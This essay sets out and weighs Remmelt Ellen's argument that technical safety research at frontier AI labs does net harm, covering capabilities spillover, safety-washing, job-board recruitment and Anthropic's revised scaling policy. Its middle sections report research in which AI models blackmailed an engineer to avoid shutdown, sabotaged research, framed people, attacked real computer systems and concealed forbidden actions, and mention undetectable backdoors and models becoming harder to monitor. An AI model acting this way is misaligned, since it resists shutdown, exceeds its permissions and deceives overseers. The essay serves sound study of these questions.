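# Remmelt Ellen's case that technical safety research at AGI labs is net harmful

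## What does Remmelt Ellen argue, and how do his reasons fit together?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are frontier labs, companies that build the most capable general AI models. All three employ people to do technical safety research, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend or to detect when they do not. In February 2024 Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the training programme AI Safety Camp, argued that a researcher who takes one of these jobs does more harm than good on average. He was writing for people worried about AI, many of whom see a safety job at a lab as a good way to act on that worry.

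Safety work at the labs takes several forms. Alignment training shapes how a model behaves, for instance with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the answers that people rate more highly. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Other teams test models for dangerous abilities or build monitors for models in use. Google DeepMind (2025) wants a monitor that rejects, or flags for review, any action whose safety is unclear. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) say that their team is Google DeepMind's main group working directly on technical approaches to existential risk from AI, and that it now focuses more on getting its methods into production. Labs also publish rules for themselves, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which lists the safeguards that the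 company will apply as its models become more dangerous.

Ellen comes from the community he criticises. He writes on the funding site Manifund that he began organising for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, in 2015 and never imagined becoming so critical of it. He co-founded its Dutch branch but no longer counts himself a member. He also helped launch AI Safety Camp, which *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11* describes as mainly a learning-by-doing programme, with room for about 40 projects and 150 people over three months. Most of its projects are technical. Ellen runs the others, which aim to pause or stop AI development. On LessWrong, where he posts as Remmelt, he gives his title as research coordinator of the camp's Stop/Pause area. He once told prospective donors that some of the camp's alumni had gone to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and that this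 was a reason not to fund the camp.

### The four reasons

Remmelt Ellen (2024) made his case in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a post of about a page published on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum on 7 February. He claims that when each possible outcome is weighted by its probability, technical safety work at AGI labs does more harm than good, even if some researchers do some good.

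He calls his first reason "interactive complexity". Safety researchers at a lab try to develop general methods for containing what a model does, while the lab's engineers make the model larger and connect it to more of the outside world. Each new part, user or connection can affect the others, and Ellen thinks the number of possible interactions grows too fast for safety methods to keep up. He gives no formula, but counting combinations shows the kind of growth he has in mind. Going from 10 components to 20 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190, and the number of possible combinations from 1,024 to more than a million.

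In the comments, Ellen places AI systems on a scale. He thinks safety engineering makes a big difference for a small model with one purpose and one group of users. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that could do most of the mental work people do, is at the far end, and he thinks nobody could control it well enough to keep it safe. Today's general-purpose models fall somewhere between. He considers progress on general safety methods for them intractable in practice at the rate the labs are scaling, because the computation inside such a model varies too much with its input, and its outputs are used in too many different settings for anyone to trace their effects.

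Ellen credits the technical argument for the claim about AGI to Forrest Landry, a systems theorist. According to Manifund, Ellen leads a project with Anders Sandberg to formalise the argument, funded by $305,000 in grants. Ellen's case against lab jobs does not require a proof of impossibility, though. In the discussion under *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, he wrote that if the problem were unsolvable in practice, that would be reason enough to restrict corporate AI development.

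His second reason is that safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research, which expands what models can do. Ellen sees two ways safety work can contribute to capabilities research. Techniques for inspecting and aligning models help engineers turn them into more useful commercial products. Safety work can also produce infohazards, meaning information that does harm by spreading. For example, a researcher who studies a dangerous ability inside a lab may give colleagues the idea of building it.

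Ellen argues that competition then changes both the labs and the people in them. He cites DeepMind's merger with Google Brain to do research with commercial uses, OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft to release ChatGPT, and Anthropic's pitch to investors for a model ten times more capable. Managers may assign product work to people who joined to do safety research, who must then comply or lose their jobs. Ellen had heard third-hand that Google was moving some of DeepMind's safety researchers' hours to preparing its Gemini model for launch, but he said he could not confirm it. He also thinks that working long hours with colleagues paid by the same company weakens a person's judgement about safety. As an example, he describes a lab researcher who offered to read his outline of the control problem but never got back to him, even after a reminder.

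The last reason is safety-washing, which means using safety work or safety talk to look more careful than one is. Scholl (2022) had used the word on LessWrong before Ellen's post, in *Safetywashing*. Lizka Vaintrob (2023), in *Beware safety-washing*, modelled it on "greenwashing" and listed some of its forms. For example, a company might set up a safety team and feature it in the media without giving it much power. Vaintrob expected the practice to mislead people into working for harmful companies, and to weaken a company's incentive to reduce harm, since it would already have the public's approval. Ellen argues that looking serious about safety helps labs recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers. He mocks the plan to build AI that will align other AI, and the pretty pictures of what goes on inside a model. His argument doesn't require researchers to be dishonest,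 and he accepts that some lab employees notice harms and take care to avoid them.

### How a small benefit becomes a net harm

Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out in the EA Forum thread that Ellen's four reasons to dislike safety jobs at AGI labs do not yet show that the jobs do harm. He wrote that interactive complexity and competitive pressure make the roles less desirable, but that it is hard to see how either could make the roles net-negative. A researcher whose methods never catch up has wasted some effort, but that alone does no harm. Cotton-Barratt allowed that safety-washing, and to some extent the entanglement with capabilities, could in principle make the roles net-negative, but he doubted that the effect was large enough. If it were, labs ought to spend less on safety, and he wanted robust arguments before he took that seriously.

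Ellen agreed about complexity. On its own it can only push the benefit towards zero, he replied, leaving aside opportunity costs, meaning whatever else the researcher could have done with the time. The harm comes from a difference between actual safety and perceived safety. Actual safety depends on what a system will do to people and to the world they live in. Perceived safety is how safe people believe the system to be, and most of that belief comes from what they hear and read, with only a small part from their own experience. His argument from there has five steps:

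1. A lab cannot carry on without people outside it: investors, customers, recruits, and regulators who let it operate.
2. These people will restrict a lab only if they believe that its systems are unsafe.
3. Restriction can improve actual safety, because a system with fewer uses and connections has fewer ways to go wrong.
4. Research inside the labs does little for actual safety, because of interactive complexity, but it does make the labs look safer.
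5. The research therefore makes restriction less likely, and so closes off the realistic way of improving actual safety.

To show how far labs depend on outsiders, Ellen imagines OpenAI causing a mass catastrophe. Staff would leave, consumers would stop buying and regulators would shut the company down. He thinks the dependence is real in ordinary times too, because managers are always looking for money to cover salaries and computing. He cites DeepMind's loss of $649 million in 2019 and suggests that such losses are why it let Google buy it. (Google bought the company in 2014, so the figure can illustrate DeepMind's dependence on a rich parent but not the motive for the sale.)

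Ellen describes two ways that perceived safety can rise. First, a product can be safe for its user, or at least look safe, whatever its effects on society, and customers judge by what they see. Second, a lab can promise that it is scaling responsibly towards a future system that will be safe for everyone. Ellen thinks this promise works on researchers in particular, who take it as a sign of virtue and excuse the company. He compares the labs with tobacco, drug and oil companies, which in his view stayed profitable by hiding the harms of their products or persuading people to dismiss them.

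Cotton-Barratt then put the argument in his own words. Better work by a lab's safety team does much more for the lab's perceived safety than for its actual safety, so the effect on perception dominates the total, and at present that effect is negative. Ellen called this "a great summary". Neither of them wrote it as arithmetic, but it fits a short sum:

Net effect = S − C − T

Ellen argues that the expected harm from technical safety research at AGI labs, through faster capabilities and misplaced trust, exceeds the expected gain in safety. In his account, interactive complexity keeps the safety gain small. The research speeds up capabilities because safety work is entangled with capabilities work, and safety-washing creates the misplaced trust. Competitive pressure reduces the safety gain when a lab wears down or redirects its safety staff, and it increases the harm from faster capabilities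 when the redirected hours go into products.

Complexity alone cannot make safety research net harmful, but it can reduce the benefits until the harms outweigh them, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a researcher's work brings 10 units of safety, 2 of harm through capabilities and 5 through misplaced trust. The net effect is +3, so the job is worth taking. If complexity cuts the safety gained to 1, the net effect falls to −6, even though the harms are unchanged. Complexity also affects the harm from misplaced trust, because if research inside the labs did make general-purpose models safe, the public's trust would be deserved and that harm would shrink.

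Cotton-Barratt accepted that the conclusion appears to follow from the premise, but he doubted what the premise assumes about S and T. He thought imperfect methods might hold up long enough to get important safety research out of AI systems themselves, which would make S considerable. He was also unsure whether safety work reassures or alarms outsiders. A team that monitors dangerous capabilities could alarm investors and regulators early enough to matter. Outsiders may also be unable to tell a strong safety team from a weak one, in which case the quality of the team's work would hardly affect T. Ellen replied that a monitoring team is excellent marketing because it advertises systems powerful enough to need one. He called the point about outsiders' ability to judge safety teams fair and said he would think about it.

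### One job or many

The sum covers the effects of a researcher's work but leaves out what would happen if that researcher stayed away. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* raised this as a matter of replaceability. If you refuse a job, someone else will do it, so only the difference between you and that person counts. On this argument, the replacement would on average be less skilled and less motivated by safety, and the safety-washing would continue a little less effectively.

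In answer to a similar question, Ellen said to consider what would happen if effective altruist organisations stopped recommending positions at the labs, rather than what one individual chooses. His target is T, which a single refusal barely changes. He is thinking especially of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that lists such jobs and disagrees with him about them. If these organisations said openly that the work had turned out badly, he expects that a whole community would see that it may need to restrict the labs, much as a protest works better when many people turn up. He would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" join the labs than have the community keep endorsing them.

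### What Ellen does not claim

Derek Shiller, another commenter on the EA Forum, asked whether it would be better if nobody at the three labs worked on safety. Ellen said it depends on the work. He would welcome employees who narrowed what their company's systems are for. Engineers in established industries settle what a machine will do, where, and for whom before they make it safe for that use. For autonomous systems, Ryan and McDermid (2024) argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that every safety case, the written argument that a system is safe enough to use, should describe the setting and environmental constraints within which the system's makers expect it to operate. Ellen does not object to safety research of this kind, though he expects lab leaders to refuse it because they want systems that work everywhere for everyone. He objects to roles that he calls close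 to ceremonial, in which a sincere person cannot hope to keep up with the scaling. He would prefer the labs to leave those posts empty and tell the public that they are pressing ahead recklessly.

Shiller doubted that even a ceremonial role is worthless. He listed several ways safety-minded employees can improve a lab's decisions, culture or disclosures from the inside. They can keep track of what the lab is doing, they eat lunch with the capabilities researchers, they will be in place if the internal politics change, and they can blow the whistle if the lab behaves recklessly. Ellen called whistleblowing "the crux for me". He wrote that if some employees did expose bad engineering practice, he would have some hope that safety researchers at the labs turn out to be a net good. This fits the rest of his argument, because whistleblowing brings a lab's perceived safety down towards its actual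 level, which makes restriction more likely. He also conceded that it would count against his conclusion if safety researchers could bring their colleagues to see why and how to stop scaling, but he had not seen this happen.

He also wants the disclosures early. The practices he lists are already happening: copying personal and copyrighted data without permission, underpaying data workers, releasing systems without testing them for the uses the company promotes, and pollution from AI hardware. A commenter on LessWrong objected that there was nothing to reveal yet, since everyone knows the labs are pursuing AGI and current models pose no existential danger. The commenter thought the time for whistleblowers would come when a lab develops AGI internally. Ellen replied that by the time AI companies can automate work profitably, their market and political power will be too entrenched. He said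 evidence of present harms would support lawsuits, criminal investigations and regulatory action well before then.

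## Does safety research at the labs make AI safer, or mainly more capable?

Ellen's sum is negative only if the safety gained, S, is small. He thinks S is small because nobody can make general-purpose AI safe. His most ambitious version of that claim is in *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, which explains Forrest Landry's reasoning about AGI in plainer terms.

### The argument that AGI cannot stay safe

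In that post, AGI means machinery that learns, maintains itself and makes its own replacement parts without people. A fully automated economy would count. GPT-4 would not, and Ellen puts it in a "fuzzy gap" between narrow and general AI. Staying safe means keeping the chance of human extinction below some acceptable limit over decades to centuries. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Keeping AGI safe takes a feedback loop. The system has to detect what is happening around it, model it, simulate the effects of its own actions, compare them with its values and correct them.
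2. Every stage of the loop misses something. Sensors pick up only some effects, for example, and small errors can grow quickly in a chaotic environment. What one stage misses, the later stages cannot correct.
3. The parts of self-maintaining machinery change over time. Parts whose side effects help them to last and multiply will become more common, whether or not anyone planned it. Ellen calls this "substrate-needs convergence".
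4. Hardware and living bodies need different conditions. Melting silicon to make chips takes more than 1,400 °C, while people need to stay near room temperature.
5. The machinery therefore gradually changes the planet to suit hardware, and people die out. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

This is at most an outline of a proof, and Ellen says he left out the formal reasoning to keep the post short. The argument has a gap between its second step and its last. Ellen accepts that all control is incomplete, and he says the real question is whether the control we can achieve exceeds the control we need. An airline can't predict every gust of wind, but it only has to keep the aircraft within certain limits. To show that AGI is different, someone would have to estimate both amounts, and the post estimates neither.

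A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable* made a similar objection. He thought the argument showed that building AGI would be unwise, but not that controlling it is logically impossible. He said intelligent beings do sometimes resist a standing temptation for generations, as Hindus in India do by not eating their cows. Ellen answered that such analogies leave out dependence. A child, he said, learns to obey partly because it depends on its parents, but self-sufficient machinery would not depend on us. That is a fair answer to the analogy, but it doesn't show that control is logically impossible.

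On the EA Forum, another commenter argued that a well-aligned AI powerful enough to run the planet would notice the drift towards conditions that suit hardware, and stop it. Ellen replied that monitoring the effects of a piece of code takes more code than the piece itself contains, and that the monitoring code has side effects of its own. Checking also takes time, and whatever the checks miss can spread. He cited a result about backdoors, which are hidden faults that a chosen input triggers. An adversary who controls a neural network's random starting values can plant a backdoor that nobody could feasibly find, even with full access to the network. This is a real limit on inspection, but it concerns faults hidden on purpose, and Ellen gives no evidence that ordinary training produces faults that are as hard to find.

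Nobody has proved that the control problem is solvable either. Ellen quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who wrote in 2021 that no one had published even a rigorous argument that it is. A reply to Yampolskiy's work in the discussion *Is AI alignment impossible* points out that even if control in his strict sense is impossible, people might still build AI that makes the future go much better than it otherwise would.

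### Would temporary safety be enough?

Cotton-Barratt hoped that imperfect methods might last long enough for AI to help with safety research. He doubted that arbitrarily powerful systems could be controlled, but his plan didn't require that, because the early help only had to prepare people for the next phase. Ellen replied that he hears this all the time from people who haven't looked into the fundamental limits of control, which he said are general and so would apply in every later phase too. He asked whether Cotton-Barratt, as a philosopher, wouldn't want a more robust argument that the plan would work. Cotton-Barratt said he would, but that lacking one didn't make the work useless.

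Landry's argument does little to counter Cotton-Barratt's plan. The process Landry describes could take centuries, which leaves time for a few years of useful work, and it starts from self-sufficient machinery that doesn't exist yet. To answer Cotton-Barratt, Ellen has to rely on his more modest claim that safety methods cannot keep up with today's scaling.

AI can already do some safety research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). For each one, Claude searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the target model for about half an hour on a single chip and tried to improve that model's scores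 on public benchmarks. Its best methods reduced all ten failures, and also worked on a benchmark it had not trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods devised for the same benchmarks by 28 experienced people, who had up to eight hours each. Giving Claude the human ideas as a starting point didn't help.

Anthropic says in *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) that it wants this kind of automation so that safety research can keep pace as AI begins to build itself. That is close to Cotton-Barratt's plan. But Chen and his co-authors picked failures that a benchmark can score, and they contrast these with problems such as supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor, where a person has to judge the result and may miss the AI's mistakes. Progress on those problems matters most for a plan to hand safety research over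 to AI.

### Can safety training keep up?

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) provides some of the best evidence on whether a safety method can cover situations its designers did not foresee. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers traced this mainly to safety training that had consisted almost entirely of conversations. That training had been enough while people mostly chatted with the models, but not once the models could use tools and act on their own. This is the kind of problem Ellen predicts, since the lab gave its models new ways to affect the world and the old safety training didn't carry over.

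The researchers then tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the tests, which only lowered the average rate from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

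They got the same improvement from a different set of examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. This set had 3 million tokens (the word fragments that models read), compared with 85 million for the largest set of temptations. The model trained on it also behaved better in a broader automated audit. Most of the benefit depended on having Claude rewrite the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

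These results count against the idea that safety methods must address every possible interaction one by one. A small amount of training about giving advice changed how a model behaved when acting alone with tools. Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved in these tests. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim to have solved the larger problem. They had no systematic evidence on whether the methods keep working as models grow, and they said their audits could not rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic.

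There is also evidence that such success is patchy. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on temptations like those in the tests, its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on the documents they had been trained on beforehand. Developers can use this to steer a model, but it also means that the same safety training may have different results in different models.

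Seven months after the blackmail study, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), which describes what Anthropic's interpretability team is working on, reported that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also reported that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The team used to aim mainly to understand fully how neural networks work. It now concentrates on research that could help with safety within 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor.

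So S is above zero for today's models, but it is unclear whether it will stay there. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. Ellen adds that partial success can itself do harm. He thinks better interpretability tools would make researchers overconfident about how much freedom they can safely give a model.

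### RLHF as a safety method and a product

The other half of the question is C, the harm that safety research does by speeding up capabilities. RLHF is the main historical case. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train an AI on a goal that is hard to write down, such as doing a good backflip. A person watches pairs of short clips of the AI's behavior and picks the better clip in each pair. A second model learns to predict those choices, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the AI. The method worked on Atari games and simulated robots, and people had to judge less than 1% of what the AI did.

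OpenAI later used RLHF to make GPT-3 follow instructions, and published the resulting model, InstructGPT, in 2022. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. In their judgment, a safety technique had improved the answers more than making the model over 100 times larger. InstructGPT was also somewhat safer, because it made things up less often. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way and released it that November.

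Christiano defended his work on RLHF in 2023. He thought it had mattered little to companies' profits up to then, because simpler methods such as imitating good answers worked nearly as well. He expected it to matter more with time, but by then other people would certainly have developed it. He also thought that holding it back would have led people to underestimate what models could do, and that progress would then have been more abrupt once they found out. He weighed any harm from RLHF against its value as a basic step towards harder alignment research.

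Ellen thinks RLHF made GPT models superficially safe and therefore easier to sell. He also argues that it deserves little credit for safety, since customers and regulators would have forced any company to do similar fine-tuning. But if other companies would have done it anyway, the inventors of RLHF sped up products less than he suggests. Christiano argues that RLHF did little harm because imitation works nearly as well. If so, RLHF also added little safety beyond what imitation would have provided.

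### Did safety researchers speed up GPT?

In September 2025 Ellen made the broader charge that a group of safety-minded researchers at OpenAI, several of whom later founded Anthropic, had greatly sped up the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Most of his history comes from a book by the journalist Karen Hao. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was overseeing safety work at OpenAI and wanted to try human feedback on a language model good enough to discuss human values. GPT-1 was too weak, so he and his team helped build larger models. For GPT-3 he wanted to use all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when most researchers considered a few dozen a lot. He argued that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible but delay releasing the model to gain time to make it safe.

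The researchers' defence was that someone else would soon have done the same. Ellen answers that nobody else was trying. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind GPT, but its leaders rejected a proposal to pool the company's computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. Chinese companies and investors also spent heavily only after ChatGPT came out. Microsoft invested its first billion dollars in OpenAI only after researchers had shown Bill Gates an enlarged GPT-2. Ellen guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

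The history makes it hard to believe that the group had no effect on timing. The estimate of a few years is much less certain, because it depends on how long Google would have kept hesitating. Ellen says that his account is not balanced and that others at OpenAI, including Ilya Sutskever, also drove the scaling. Most of what he describes is capabilities research by people who cared about safety. It shows how easily someone at a lab can move between safety and capabilities work, but it is weaker evidence about researchers who spend years on audits or interpretability. The closest link to safety research is that Amodei wanted a bigger model so that there would be something worth aligning.

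### How far do safety and capabilities overlap?

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2024 that advances in safety and alignment almost always bring powerful AI closer. Like Ellen, he thinks companies turn alignment methods into products, and he adds that they use them to build better tools for their own developers. Interpretability helps engineers understand what they are building, so they build it faster. An obedient or truthful model can help someone build a dangerous one.

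Critch doesn't conclude that researchers should stop. He thinks faster progress sometimes makes people safer, for instance if it prevents a sudden jump later, when much more computing power is available. He was glad that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, because it let the public see what was coming. He advises researchers to work out who will receive an idea and what they will do with it. The advice also applies outside the labs, because a lab can use any alignment method that a university or nonprofit publishes. Refusing a lab job therefore removes less of C than it seems, unless the researcher also chooses work that labs cannot turn into products.

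In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues tried to measure part of the overlap between safety and capabilities. They combined dozens of language models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capabilities score per model, using the weighting that best captured the differences between models. Then they checked how closely this score tracked results on safety benchmarks. The correlation was about 0.8 for both TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and ETHICS, a test of moral judgement. More capable models were less safe on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, because they had more of that knowledge.

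A high correlation shows that a model can score better on some "safety" tests simply because it is larger or better trained. A lab could then present ordinary progress as progress on safety. This weakens some of the evidence for S, but it doesn't show that safety research makes models more capable, and it leaves C unmeasured.

The automated research by Chen and colleagues comes closer to separating safety from capability. Claude had to improve a model's safety scores while largely preserving its general abilities, and it did this for all ten failures, so the gains did not come from making the model more capable. But the experiment also links the two in a different way, because Claude's work was safety research only by virtue of the benchmarks it was given. An AI that can read papers, invent training methods and test them could do the same with capabilities benchmarks, so a lab that learns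 to automate safety research also learns a good deal about automating capabilities research.

### What would cancel out a researcher's contribution?

Nobody has measured C for a single researcher, but we can ask how large it would have to be. This came up in the comments on an essay by Joe Rogero, who advises software engineers not to work at frontier labs. One commenter wrote that if the labs have even a 20% chance of aligning superintelligence, raising it to 20.01% would be an incredible achievement for one person. Another replied that it depends on how the same person affects everyone else's chances.

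Suppose the labs have a 20% chance of solving alignment and outside researchers have an 80% chance, given enough time. Suppose too that the chances are independent and that one success is enough. A gain at the labs matters only in the 20% of cases where the outsiders fail, so an extra 0.01 percentage points there adds 0.002 points to the overall chance. A loss for the outsiders matters in the 80% of cases where the labs fail. The loss that cancels the gain is therefore:

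0.01 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.0025 percentage points

If the researcher speeds up AI enough to lower the outsiders' chance by more than that, the job does net harm. If the outsiders' chance is also only 20%, the break-even loss becomes 0.01 × 0.8 / 0.8 = 0.01 points, four times as large.

If the outsiders' chance grows evenly to 80% over 20 years, they gain 4 percentage points a year, and a researcher would cancel out their own contribution by bringing superintelligence forward by about five and a half hours. If it grows to only 20%, the researcher would have to bring superintelligence forward by more than three and a half days to do the same.

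The assumption of independence is doubtful, because outsiders learn from what labs publish, and labs have to adopt what outsiders discover. Ellen would also reject the starting odds. He doesn't expect anyone to solve alignment for AGI, and he wants outsiders to have time to restrict the labs. If a researcher adds nothing to the labs' chance of success, the job is harmful if it takes away any of that time. A reader who thinks the blackmail results will carry over to stronger models has a benefit to weigh against the lost time, and needs to know how many hours or days one researcher takes away.

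## Does safety work earn the labs trust they do not deserve?

On Ellen's account, a researcher whose work does not make superintelligence arrive any sooner can still do harm through T, misplaced trust in the lab. Suppose a lab publishes a careful study of how its model reasons. An engineer who worries about AI reads it and applies for a job there, perhaps on a product team. A business choosing a chatbot takes the study as a sign of care and buys the lab's. A legislator who had been considering a cap on the size of models hears that serious people at the lab are working on the problem, and instead asks the lab only to publish its own rules.

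The part of the argument about legislators holds only if safety work raises trust in the lab, the lab deserves less trust than it gets, and people who trust the lab press less for restrictions. A survey could test the first claim. The second depends on what the lab does later, when keeping its word goes against its interests. The third is the hardest to test, because legislators have many other reasons to leave an industry alone.

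There is little direct evidence on any of them. Nobody seems to have surveyed voters, customers or officials on whether a lab's safety research makes them trust it more. There also seem to be no hiring figures that separate engineers who joined a lab because of its safety work from those who would have joined anyway. Lobbying records can show what a company asked for, but not whether its safety research persuaded anyone to agree. That leaves testimony, one lab's record of promises, and some experiments on environmental policy.

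The testimony is mostly about recruitment. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who accused Anthropic and its staff of using the company's safety commitments to recruit people worried about AI and to dismiss critics. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, partly agreed. He thought talk of not pushing the frontier of AI had mattered more to recruits, but that the scaling policy "definitely played some role". Ruben Bloom recalled Anthropic staff telling him in 2022 that he should worry less because the company would not push the frontier. All of these people belong to a small community that reads lab policies closely, so their memories are weak evidence about customers or voters. They also describe the effect of promises, which may reassure people more than research papers do.

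### The 80,000 Hours job board

Labs can also gain trust from people who recommend them. In May 2023 Ellen emailed staff at 80,000 Hours about the OpenAI and Anthropic jobs on its board. The board described its listings as "handpicked" to help readers tackle the world's most pressing problems, and introduced Anthropic as an AI safety and research company. Ellen guessed that at least half the readers knew little of the labs' history. Some of the jobs, such as IT support at OpenAI and product management at Anthropic, had little to do with safety. He asked how the staff weighed a recruit's influence on safety against "align-washing", his word at the time for safety-washing. The staff removed one job, for a software engineer on a human data team, because it looked more focused on capabilities than it had in the original advertisement.

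Ellen published the email in the discussion of his February 2024 post. Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours replied that a lab job, even one outside safety, could be the best step for some readers, and that this was the main reason for listing such jobs. Conor Barnes, who runs the job board, said that since the previous June the labs' entries had linked to an article on whether to work at one. Staff had accidentally deleted the links a few weeks earlier while changing a database. He restored them and took down a prompt engineering job. Ellen thanked him but asked how many people read the article before applying. He also complained that the staff kept stating their disagreement without engaging with his reasons.

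In the LessWrong comments on *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, a commenter asked Hilton about a "halo effect". The commenter suggested that because people know 80,000 Hours for wanting to do good, its recommendation might improve a lab's image, much as one brand gains from a partnership with another. If so, the commenter asked, did the benefit of having safety-minded people inside the lab outweigh this drawback? Nobody from 80,000 Hours answered in that thread.

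The issue came back in the summer of 2024, after safety researchers had left OpenAI in two waves and the company had threatened to take back departing employees' vested shares if they criticised it. Raemon (2024), in *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board*, argued that 80,000 Hours should stop giving OpenAI free marketing. Barnes replied that a listing was not an endorsement, and that he had already cut OpenAI's listings to security and direct safety roles. He said that even if OpenAI were reckless, the world would be better off if its models didn't leak. Raemon asked how he would recognise a safety job in name only. Barnes said he would reconsider a team that published no relevant safety research for about a year.

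Elizabeth, another commenter, doubted that the listings helped anyone, because a person qualified for a safety job at OpenAI would already know such jobs existed. If she is right, a listing adds little to S, and its main effect is the halo. One participant said they would think better of the board's approach if a survey found that fewer than 10% of its visitors took a listing as an endorsement. Nobody seems to have run that survey, though it would be cheap. Barnes accepted that implied endorsement could be a problem and rewrote the warnings.

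80,000 Hours now gives much harsher warnings about the labs. In *Anthropic*, its job board's 2026 entry on the company, it writes that frontier labs are "gambling with our future" by racing towards AI that improves itself. It advises readers to take a safety role at one only if they have a confident case for the role's impact and have checked that case with other people. It now introduces Anthropic as a research and product company. But its directory still lists 39 jobs at Anthropic and 28 each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all in safety, policy or security. In the 2024 thread, a critic had complained that it still listed 33 at Anthropic.

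In *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), Barnes's team at 80,000 Hours explains that the organisation has also stopped posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, because it expects AI to matter far more. That may steer more experienced people towards AI, though many of the AI jobs on the board are at nonprofits and in government.

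80,000 Hours has made several of the changes Ellen asked for, including a warning that applicants see before they click through, but not the main one, which was to stop recommending lab jobs altogether. A critic in the 2024 discussion thought no disclaimer could undo the good impression that a listing gives of a lab. Readers might even infer that a job is especially valuable if a careful organisation lists it despite such a warning.

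### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a better test of whether the trust was misplaced, because the company wrote down in advance what it would do. The first version, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. It committed Anthropic to "pause the scaling", delay new models, or both, whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures. Anthropic also promised in the announcement to write the safeguards for level 4 before it reached level 3.

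Some employees treated these as firm commitments. When a critic wrote that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, the researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub) replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic must not have read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company so that it could not later back out.

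Anthropic first loosened the policy in small ways. In October 2024 it reported some minor lapses, such as finishing a round of tests three days late, and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025 it put its level 3 safeguards into use and amended the level 3 security standard so that the standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. Level 4 was still largely undefined in February 2026, when the company rewrote the whole policy and gave up its commitment to pause unilaterally.

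Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite:

1. Its tests could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were out before the results came in.
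2. The political climate had turned against regulation, and governments had not stepped in as the company had hoped.
3. One company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. The think tank RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company wouldn't help anyone by stopping model training while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

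The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company publishes safety goals and grades its own progress, but doesn't treat the goals as hard commitments. It also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and outside experts must review the report in some circumstances. An April 2026 revision made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause if it thinks it should.

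Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside Anthropic, points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including when competitors made no similar commitments. He concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people could easily get the impression that the policy was a binding promise. Thomas went further, writing that Anthropic and many of its employees, himself included, had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were, and that this showed "pretty poor judgement".

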